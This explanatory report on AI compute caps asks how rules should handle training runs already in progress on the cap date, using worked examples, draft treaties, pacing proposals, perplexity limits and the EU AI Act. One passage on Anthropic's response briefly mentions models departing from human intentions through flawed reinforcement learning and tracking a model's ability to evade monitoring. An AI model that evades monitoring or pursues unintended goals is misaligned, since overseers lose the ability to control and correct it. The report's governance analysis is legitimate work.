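# Training runs already in progress when an AI compute cap takes effect

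## What a compute cap is and what it means for a run to be in progress

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, no developer could lawfully use more than a thousand trillion trillion of these operations to train a model. The largest training runs last for months, so on the day the cap takes effect (the cap date), some developers will probably be partway through runs that would finish above the limit. Whoever drafts the cap has to decide whether those runs must stop, may finish, or fall under some intermediate rule.

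No compute cap is in force anywhere, and hardly anyone has written about this problem. The nearest existing laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both allow developers of frontier models to exceed 10^26 FLOP, but doing so triggers safety duties, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explained in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### Stages of training, and checkpoints

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. A training run sets those numbers. The chips take in a batch of text as tokens (words and fragments of words), compute the model's prediction for each token, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months.

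Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and to behave as helpful and honest assistants.

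Post-training used to be a small finishing step, but figures 机器之心 gave for several OpenAI models show that it no longer is. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's in-house index of general capability, however, the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss (0.876) but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 therefore seems to have come after pretraining. A cap that counted only pretraining would leave out the training behind that improvement, so the cap in the examples below counts both stages towards one total.

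During a run, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the rest of the training state, such as the position in the data. Hardware failures are routine in a cluster of many thousands of chips, and with a recent checkpoint the developer loses hours of work instead of weeks. Post-training also starts from a pretraining checkpoint, and a developer can go back to an old checkpoint and pretrain it further. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thought it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. If a cap halts a run, the developer still has a partly trained model and can resume training it wherever enough suitable chips are free.

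A run in progress is a training run that began before the cap date and that the developer plans to take above the cap after that date. The term includes a run that has already passed the cap by then, if the developer intends to continue it.

### Counting the operations

There are two common ways to work out how many FLOP a run uses. One starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

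Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. The rest is lost to waiting for data from memory or other chips, and to breakdowns. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, has a peak of about 9.9×10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it delivers about 4×10^14 operations per second, or 3.4×10^19 per day. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

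The other method starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find the right adjustment takes about four more. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 133 trillion tokens would use 6 × (5×10^12) × (1.33×10^14), or about 4×10^27 FLOP. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those the formula counts only the active ones. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model spends much of its computation generating attempts, at roughly two operations per active parameter per token, before it learns anything from them.

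Having both formulas is useful because they draw on different evidence. An inspector who can see the chips and the power meter can apply the hardware formula without knowing anything about the model, while the developer's plan supplies the numbers for the other. If the two totals differ by much, the difference needs explaining. Outsiders who can see neither the hardware nor the plan have to guess. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimated the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. Such estimates might be good enough for research, but they would be a weak basis for shutting down a run.

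A count of operations is ambiguous unless it specifies their precision. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A rule that counts every operation alike therefore treats an 8-bit run as about twice the size of a 16-bit run that kept the same chips busy for the same time. Nesov faced this ambiguity when trying to interpret Anthropic's published figures, which did not specify the kind of operation. The examples below assume 16-bit arithmetic.

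### Why a cap limits a total, and the gap this leaves

A legislator could regulate computation in more than one way. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, a threshold can apply to total compute, in FLOP, or to processing speed, in FLOP per second. A cap on training applies to the total because that is what shapes the model. Half the chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations and produce much the same result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* includes a small-scale illustration. Sixteen H100s, a cluster so small that inspectors probably could not monitor it reliably,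 would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days. (That figure implies chips working at their full 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation the job would take five years.)

MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but people learn what a model can do only after training it. They can estimate its FLOP before training starts and check the estimate by monitoring the chips, though FLOP are only a rough measure of capability. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster.

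Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 make that weakness look worse. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan went further, saying a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. This is a serious objection to compute caps in general, but it doesn't remove the problem of unfinished runs and may make it recur. If better algorithms keep making a cap less effective, regulators will have to keep lowering it, and each reduction will bring a new cap date with its own set of unfinished runs.

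The gap arises because the cap limits a total, which includes operations the developer performed before the cap existed. If the cap limited speed instead, every developer could comply by slowing down on the cap date. Suppose a run stands at 1.6×10^27 FLOP on the day a cap of 10^27 begins, and the rule reads "no one may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP". One reading is that the run must stop at once, since every further operation adds to an unlawful total. But a lawyer for the developer could argue that only operations after the cap date count, so the company may use another 10^27 FLOP and take the model to 2.6×10^27. A bolder argument is that the rule only forbids starting such runs and doesn't apply to one that began lawfully. The wording supports all three readings about equally well, and billions of dollars may depend on which one applies.

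Compute caps are part of a wider debate in late 2026 about slowing AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting the share of computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. None of these measures caps the FLOP used for a single model. Anthropic's delay was also easier than stopping a run in progress, because pretraining had not begun.

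### How large the largest runs are, and how long they last

The largest training run on public record, according to Epoch AI, used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If the largest runs had kept to that pace after Grok 4, they would have reached about 4×10^27 FLOP in the last months of 2026.

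It is far from clear that they have. McCandlish's figure is much lower, and according to backslashN it includes post-training. But it covers "most" Claude models, so the biggest may have used more, as Nesov pointed out. His own guess for the run that Anthropic postponed is about 1.5×10^27, which would put it above a 10^27 cap, though this is only one informed outsider's estimate. These numbers also describe only the final training run. Epoch AI's definition of "training compute" excludes the experiments that come before it, which can use more compute in total than the run itself.

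There is less evidence on how long training runs last. Epoch AI looked at 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months because chips and algorithms keep improving, so beyond some length a developer gets a better model by starting later. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs will reach that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating back from May 2027 gives roughly seven and a half months for a frontier run at the end of 2026. This figure has wide error bars, and developers seldom publish the actual dates of their runs.

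The longer training runs last, the more of them will be in progress when a cap takes effect. If ten runs above the cap start each year, spread evenly, and each lasts 120 days, about three are under way on an average day. If each lasts seven and a half months, about six are. Whoever sets the cap date cannot avoid the problem by choosing a day with few or no runs under way, unless developers happen to start and finish their runs together.

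### Four example runs

In this hypothetical example, the cap is 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of the Grok 4 run. Three developers have each planned a run of 4×10^27 FLOP over 120 days, or 3.3×10^25 FLOP a day. Each run needs about 970,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, based on the hardware formula. It would use 2.8 billion chip-hours and cost about $5.6 billion at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

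These numbers are large but realistic. Epoch AI put the capacity of one Anthropic and Amazon data center, at New Carlisle, at roughly 700,000 H100s, and by November 2026 it listed a different site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, as the world's largest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs, a rival type of AI chip, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same listing puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so a run like this would use a bit over 40% of such a budget while it lasted. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars. The example works out at $1.4 million for the same amount, which is close given how much chip prices vary. At $4 per chip-hour, every dollar figure below would double.

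Runs A, B and C follow this plan and differ only in how far along they are on the cap date. Run D is smaller. It has finished pretraining at 9×10^26 FLOP, and its developer plans another 6×10^26 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.5×10^27.

| Run | Position on the cap date | FLOP used | Share of plan | Chip cost so far | Room left under the cap | Planned FLOP beyond that room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
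| A | Day 48 of 120 | 1.6×10^27 | 40% | $2.2 billion | None | 2.4×10^27 |
| B | Day 15 of 120 | 5×10^26 | 12.5% | $700 million | 5×10^26 | 3×10^27 |
| C | One hour in | 1.4×10^24 | 0.035% | $1.9 million | Just under 10^27 | 3×10^27 |
| D | Pretraining finished | 9×10^26 | 60% | $1.3 billion | 10^26 | 5×10^26 |

Run A passed 10^27 FLOP on day 30, when doing so was legal. Its developer cannot bring the total back under the cap, and 72 days of planned training remain.

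Run B is still under the limit and would cross it in another 15 days. Even on the strictest reading of the rule, its developer could continue until then, but a run planned for 120 days would be only a quarter complete. Run C would exceed the cap by as much as Run B, but its developer has used only about 1/360 as much compute so far. Run C may be a genuine run that happened to start that morning, or somebody may have started it to have a run in progress when the cap took effect. For the first hour, the two would look much the same.

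Run D raises a different problem, which is whether pretraining and reinforcement learning count as a single run. Its developer already has a complete pretrained model, which is below the cap, and can lawfully do one sixth of the planned reinforcement learning before reaching 10^27. If the two stages count as one run, Run D is in progress and 60% complete. If they count separately, pretraining is over and reinforcement learning has not begun, so no run is in progress on the cap date.

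## What current proposals and laws say about runs already under way

Compute caps tend to be written for future runs. They set a limit, require developers to ask permission before they start, and provide for inspections. A run that began before the cap existed doesn't fit this sequence well, and what happens to it usually depends on definitions written for some other purpose.

### MIRI's draft agreement

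*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the most detailed draft. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be lawful if on-site inspectors from both countries approved them in writing before training began. A new Coalition Technical Body would administer the rules.

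The articles on definitions and training contain no clause about runs that are under way when the agreement enters into force. The closest provision requires a country that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the Technical Body and stop it. The run may resume only with that body's approval. This provision sits among the rules on inspection, so it was probably meant for violators caught later, but its wording is broad enough to cover Run A on the day the agreement takes effect.

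The draft sets no criteria for approving a resumption, but it gives each member of the coalition's Executive Council (at first only the United States and China) a veto over the Technical Body's decisions. Either government could therefore keep the other country's runs stopped indefinitely.

A developer might instead ask for an exception. The Technical Body may authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, and these can include runs above 10^24 FLOP. In an online version of the draft, *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for the same exceptions. Either procedure could give a run in progress a completion allowance, which is permission to use a stated amount of computation beyond the cap. The developer would have to argue that the activity was safe, and having already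 spent $2.2 billion is not one of the listed grounds.

Run A stands at 1.6×10^27 FLOP, 1,600 times the limit, so it would have to stop unless further training counts as post-training. The draft defines post-training as training after pretraining, but also includes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". The online *Article II* has nearly identical wording. The checkpoint that Run A's developer holds on the cap date is arguably such an AI, because it exists, can perform tasks, and has been trained with about three times as much computation as Grok 4. If it qualifies, all further training is post-training and the developer may use another 10^23 FLOP. At Run A's pace of 3.9×10^20 operations per second, that would take just over four minutes.

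The ambiguity therefore hardly matters for a frontier run, but it matters a good deal for much smaller runs, where treating the checkpoint as an existing AI becomes the stricter interpretation. For example, a run might have used 3×10^23 FLOP and be due to end at 9×10^23. If the law treats it as one continuing run, it stays below 10^24 and can finish, given approval. If the law treats the checkpoint as an existing AI, the developer gets 10^23 more and has to stop at 4×10^23, less than halfway through the plan. This second interpretation is stricter for any run that has used less than 9×10^23 FLOP, the point at which both allow the same amount of further training. A university or start-up could lose most of a run that would have been legal had it begun a week later.

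This result seems unintended. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the lower limit is for models that predate the agreement, of which 50 to 100 had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights (the trained parameters) of many such models. Governments cannot realistically stop people from using those, but they can prevent large modifications. That reasoning concerns finished models that are already public, not half-trained checkpoints on a company's own servers. The drafters would probably say that Run A must stop and that the small run may continue. If so, the agreement needs another sentence to make that clear.

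Run D is easier to classify because its pretraining is over. Its reinforcement learning is post-training on any reading, so the developer may use only 10^23 of the planned 6×10^26 FLOP, or one part in 6,000.

The rules for medium-sized runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, also have a gap. Countries must report these runs "prior to initiation", and inspectors must approve them before training starts, which is impossible for a run that has already begun. Read literally, the rules either put every such run in breach on the first day or don't require approval for it, in which case it continues unsupervised. In the online version, a new run counts as approved after 30 days without a response, but there is no equivalent for a run already under way.

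The draft gives countries 120 days to locate chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and register them, but its article on training has no grace period. The training ban would therefore apply immediately, while some of the means of checking it might not be in place for up to four months. Run A needs only another 72 days, so it could finish before the registration deadline. In practice nobody could hide a run on 970,000 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks. A run on a few thousand chips might well finish before anyone looked for it.

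The draft also lets the Director-General change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council confirms it. Suppose inspectors have approved a run of 8×10^23 FLOP, and the Director-General lowers the limit to 3×10^23 when the run is half finished. The articles on training and on the coalition's powers leave open whether the earlier approval survives. If it doesn't, the developer might have to stop the run and then see the old limit return a month later. If regulators keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve, new limits could affect runs in progress repeatedly, not only when the cap first takes effect.

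### Other proposals for a strict cap

Other proposals set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 with a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and a separate 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues both set the limit at 10^27, the cap used in the four example runs. The last two columns below apply each limit to those examples.

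| Proposal | Limit on training (FLOP) | Time to reach it at the pace of Runs A, B and C | Example runs already above it on the cap date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 43 minutes | A, B, C and D |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 43 minutes | A, B, C and D |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 7 hours | A, B and D |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 30 days | A |
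| Aguirre | 10^27 | 30 days | A |

A large run crosses a cap of 10^24 within its first hour, so almost none would still be approaching the cap when it takes effect. Even Run C, which began that morning, is already over it. A large run takes a month to reach a cap of 10^27, so a rule could treat runs below the cap differently from runs above it.

The treaty by Miotti and Wasil is the harshest of these texts for a run in progress. Its parties would prohibit the development of AI systems above the threshold and also their "deployment, transfer, possession and use". Run A's developer would have to stop training and could not legally keep the saved checkpoint. Grok 4 and most other leading models of the past few years would also be illegal to keep. None of the treaty's thirteen articles exempts existing models or unfinished runs. The treaty mentions runs partway through training only in a passage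 on emergency plans, which would require governments to show that they could stop a run before it crossed the threshold or immediately afterwards.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second country ratified it, and for each later country 30 days after that country ratified, so there would be no single cap date. At the pace of the examples, a developer could use another 2×10^27 FLOP in 60 days, but it would have little reason to rush to finish a model it would then have to destroy.

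Caps with the same number can differ because proposals count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations. Taken literally, that would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern run, which developers do in 16 or 8 bits. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

The best guide to the three remaining proposals is the survey by Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories. They found that both of the 10^27 proposals include pre-training approval by an authority, licences for developers or users, and "kill-switches" for chips. Pre-training approval raises the same difficulty as in MIRI's draft, since a run already in progress can no longer be approved before it starts. A kill-switch could stop such a run, but that doesn't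 settle whether anyone should use it. None of the survey's categories covers runs under way when an agreement starts. This is only weak evidence that the proposals lack transition rules, because Koopmanschap and Barten were studying enforcement and had no particular reason to look for them.

### Proposals that pause or ration training

Some proposals restrict what developers may do with their chips, which avoids the question of what counts towards a total. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, offers the US government four options. Each would affect a half-finished run differently.

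The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use all their computing power for inference (running existing models) for outside customers, and to leave idle any chips they can't use that way. Every example run, including Run D's reinforcement learning, would stop on the same day, however far along it was. The AI Futures Project admits that companies could stockpile training data and that their staff would keep finding ways to make inference more efficient. It describes the pause as a stopgap until the government has measures in place that allow training to resume. Developers would presumably keep their checkpoints in the meantime, though the proposal doesn't cover this.

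A longer-lasting alternative is to ration computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70% of theirs to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. As with the speed limit in section 1, every developer could comply on the first day by slowing down. How much a run would slow depends on its share of the company's chips. If Run A had been using half of them, it would have a tenth of its former capacity, and the remaining 72 days of training would take almost two years. Few developers would bother, but the rule would not forbid the run, and a company that thought the model worth the wait could finish it lawfully.

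The AI Futures Project also suggests restricting which models companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Run A's developer could complete the run on schedule and sell the model, but would have to wait nine months before using it to help build the next one. The group's last and most ambitious option is a ceiling on the total risk each company creates, for example an average of about 1% existential risk a month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period. A run in progress would have no special status, and the assessors would have to judge whether continuing it kept the company under the ceiling.

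The same group's longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a pause agreed between the United States and China and extended to the rest of the world. Governments declare their computing infrastructure, all new training runs pause during negotiations, and training later resumes under rules that require frontier companies to share their algorithms. The pause would probably also stop runs already under way, although "new" could be read to exempt them, because the likely method of checking compliance is to verify that chips are doing only inference. If so, Run A would stop, and could continue after the negotiations if its developer were willing to share its methods with competitors.

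### Limits on a measured result

All the limits so far apply to what goes into training. Another approach is to limit what comes out. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Both start from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that really do come next in a test text:

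loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki suggested that developers voluntarily commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. No legislature has proposed to enact such limits.

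A limit like this is simple to apply to a run in progress. An auditor tests the latest checkpoint, and if its loss is still above the limit, training may continue until the loss reaches it. The auditor does not need to know when the run began or how many operations it has used, so Run A's 1.6×10^27 FLOP would be irrelevant. But a promise not to cross the limit does not cover a developer whose checkpoint is already below it on the day the limit takes effect. A FLOP cap has a similar gap.

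The timing of the measurement matters a lot. Developers end training with a cooldown, in which they reduce the size of each adjustment and the model improves quickly. A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore understates how good the model will soon be. Differences in loss between models can also be small. GPT-4.5's loss was only about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, based on the figures in section 1. A developer close to the limit could postpone the cooldown, keep the measured loss just above the limit for months, and finish training when the limit moved.

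Auditors might be able to detect abilities that a developer has deliberately obscured to meet a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that they read the training code and data, and also give the model some extra training to bring those abilities out. For an unfinished run, the extra training could be a trial cooldown on a copy of the checkpoint. The paper illustrates the need for such checks with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. Nobody would get away with that trick, but subtler ones exist, and it may be unclear whether a change of tokenizer (the program that divides text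 into tokens) is cheating or ordinary engineering. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that different tokenizers and training data produce different scores anyway, which makes companies hard to compare.

Anthropic responded on 4 December 2026. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and praised loss as a research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, he objected that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also thought developers could very easily make their loss figures look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce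 models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

This disagreement matters for Run D, whose pretraining loss is final. If that loss is above the limit, the developer may carry out all 6×10^26 FLOP of its planned reinforcement learning, and ten times as much on top of that. Under the 10^27 cap, it would have to stop after a sixth of the planned amount. Kaplan's additional measures would make Run D subject to a limit again, but the developer might not know in advance when it would have to stop, because the reinforcement learning would be lawful until tests showed that the model had become too capable.

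Larsen and colleagues also examine a cruder version of Pachocki's idea, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than existing ones for at least the next few months. Runs A, B and C could then continue until they matched the best model already trained, but would have to stop at roughly the point where they became worth their cost. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They note that Pachocki's post doesn't say who would do the judging.

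### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting computation the developer intends to use. Run C's developer would therefore be covered within the first hour, after using about 1% of the threshold amount. The statute also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run's total, so Run D's two stages would count together. It sets no ceiling on compute, so it does not address whether an unfinished run may continue.

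The European Union's AI Act sets compliance deadlines for general-purpose AI models according to their release date. Duties for providers of these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, with further safety duties for the largest models. Under Article 111(3), providers whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

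Article 111(3) does not depend on when training started or how much of it was complete, so a run in progress is in the same position as one that has not started. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and so, assuming it offered the model in the EU from the start, has two years to bring it into line. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the deadline, and got no extra time, even though the model's training must have been largely or entirely finished by the deadline.

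The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines softened this a little. Providers of models already on the market need not retrain them, or make them unlearn data, if they cannot put right what they did in the past. Companies that were training a model for release after the deadline, and expected difficulty complying on time, were to tell the Commission's AI Office how and when they would comply. The office promised to take their situation into account. This is guidance on enforcement and gives companies no right to a later deadline.

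The Act also eased the transition by starting the Commission's enforcement powers over these models a year after the duties began. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer that was midway through a run in August 2025 and released the model that winter had to comply fully from the day of release, but for several months the Commission could not fine it for falling short.

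The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, presents the changes as help for companies that leaves the main provisions in place. The Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October, gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. The Commission's original proposal for these amendments, from November 2025, moved several other deadlines but did not change Article 111(3). A provider relying on the August 2027 date should still check it against the amended text.

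Market placement would be a strange trigger for a compute cap, though it is a sensible one for duties about documentation and copyright, which matter mostly once people can use a model. The Act largely exempts research and development before release, so a cap with the same trigger would not apply while a run was under way. It could also miss models that a company keeps for its own use. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's recently published charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026.

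If a legislature copied the EU rule and exempted any model on the market before the cap date, none of the four example runs would qualify at first, but their developers could quickly change that. Run D's developer could release its finished pretrained model the day before the cap, and Run A's could start selling even a rough checkpoint. The Commission's guidelines treat further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that principle, Run A's developer could present its remaining 72 days of training as an update to an existing product.

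## Deciding what counts as one run and when it began

A rule that treats runs in progress differently from new ones has to define which event starts a run and which work belongs to it. In the four examples, the first definition determines whether Run C, one hour old on the cap date, began in time, and the second determines whether Run D is unfinished or already over. The rule may also set a cutoff date by which a run must qualify for a completion allowance, and legislators can make this earlier than the cap date.

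### Choosing a start event

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes how a developer's plans become firmer before training. The developer plans infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, designs the model 1 to 3 months ahead, and runs small-scale experiments 2 to 6 weeks ahead. It then commits its chips and begins training. The table compares five events that a law could treat as the start, using the costs and pace of Runs A, B and C.

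| Start event | What it proves | Cost of faking it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a notice | The developer had stated a plan by that date | Almost nothing | Companies with lawyers and early warning of the cap |
| Reserving chips | The developer has access to enough hardware | A cancellation fee, or nothing if it owns the chips | Owners of large fleets |
| Preparing data | The developer has a dataset | Little, since it can reuse an old one | Established developers |
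| First weight update of the full-size model | The model exists and the training code works | About $700 in chip time | Anyone with brief access to 1,000 or so H100s |
| First checkpoint above 10^25 FLOP | The developer has trained at scale for hours | About $14 million | Developers with the most chips |

Nobody can dispute the date of a notice, because the regulator receives it. EU law already relies on notices. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP. But a developer could file notices for ten runs and start only those that turned out to be useful.

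Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit their chips, because regulators then get fairly reliable figures before the developer spends most of the money. That makes sense for an early warning, but the moment is too vague for a legal start date. The study puts it days to two weeks before training in one passage and three to four weeks before in another. A start-up that rents its chips has a dated contract with a cloud provider, but a company with its own data centers can reserve chips by internal memo and keep using them for something else. Prepared data is even weaker evidence, because one dataset can be used to train several models.

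The first weight update is the natural technical start of a run, but it takes very little compute. If each update of the 5-trillion-parameter model from section 1 uses 16 million tokens, as in the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 405B, one update takes about 5×10^20 FLOP. The cluster in the examples performs that in just over a second. Around 1,000 H100s, which could hold the model and its training state, would need about 20 minutes.

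A checkpoint above 10^25 FLOP is much harder to fake, unless the developer passes off an old one as new. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes seven hours at the pace of the examples but three days with a tenth of the chips, so a smaller developer has to start earlier to meet the same deadline.

A combined definition would avoid most of these problems, though no published draft contains one. It might say that a run begins with the first weight update of the full-size model, provided that by the cutoff date the developer has filed a notice and saved a checkpoint above 1% of the cap (10^25 FLOP for a cap of 10^27). If the cutoff date were also the cap date, Runs A and B would have begun in time, but Run C, at 1.4×10^24 FLOP, would not. This definition doesn't settle how much more computation a run should need to qualify for a completion allowance.

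Some training has no clear beginning. Erben and colleagues expect that developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model and compute accumulates with no clear end point either. Resuming pretraining from an old checkpoint raises a similar problem. If the run dates from the original pretraining, any company with a two-year-old checkpoint can say that its run started two years ago. If the run is entirely new, the earlier compute isn't counted. The drafter can avoid both results by counting the FLOP used to produce the old checkpoint, since they contributed to the model, but dating the run from when the developer resumes training under its declared plan.

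### Which computation belongs to the run

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Three published sets of rules go further. The European Commission counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count the operations that update the final model's parameters, plus those that produce training material specific to the model's current state. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, is a shorter list of principles. All three are meant for deciding who has to report to a regulator or take extra safety measures, but under a cap they could also determine whether a multibillion-dollar run is legal.

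A run that restarts after a failure is still the same run if the developer reloads the last checkpoint and continues with the same plan, however long the interruption. The work done between that checkpoint and the failure probably shouldn't count, because the final model contains nothing from it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches for the same reason. If Run A's developer found that training had gone wrong and went back two days, it would discard 6.7×10^25 FLOP, over a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

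All three sets of rules also exclude small trial runs that the developer discards. Scher and colleagues are stricter. Their definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for good training settings if these update a model's parameters, so a big enough search would be a run in its own right. Under a cap on single models, a trial counts if the developer keeps its weights. If a trial goes well and the developer continues training from it, the run and its FLOP count began with the trial.

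When a developer branches a run from a shared checkpoint, the rule should either protect a single named branch or make all the branches share one allowance. Suppose Run A's developer copies the checkpoint it holds on the cap date, then completes one copy as a general assistant and the other as a coding model. Each model takes 4×10^27 FLOP in total, but the developer has used 6.4×10^27, because the two models share the first 1.6×10^27. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in any six-month period. This saves paperwork under a reporting law, but under a cap that lets runs in progress finish, it would let a developer turn one unfinished run into any number of finished models.

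The counting rules differ most when a developer builds a model out of earlier ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists reusing components and expanding an existing model among the known ways to stay below a compute threshold. A developer might train a model with 9×10^26 FLOP, add layers, and train it with another 9×10^26. The European Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights, so its total would be 1.8×10^27 FLOP.

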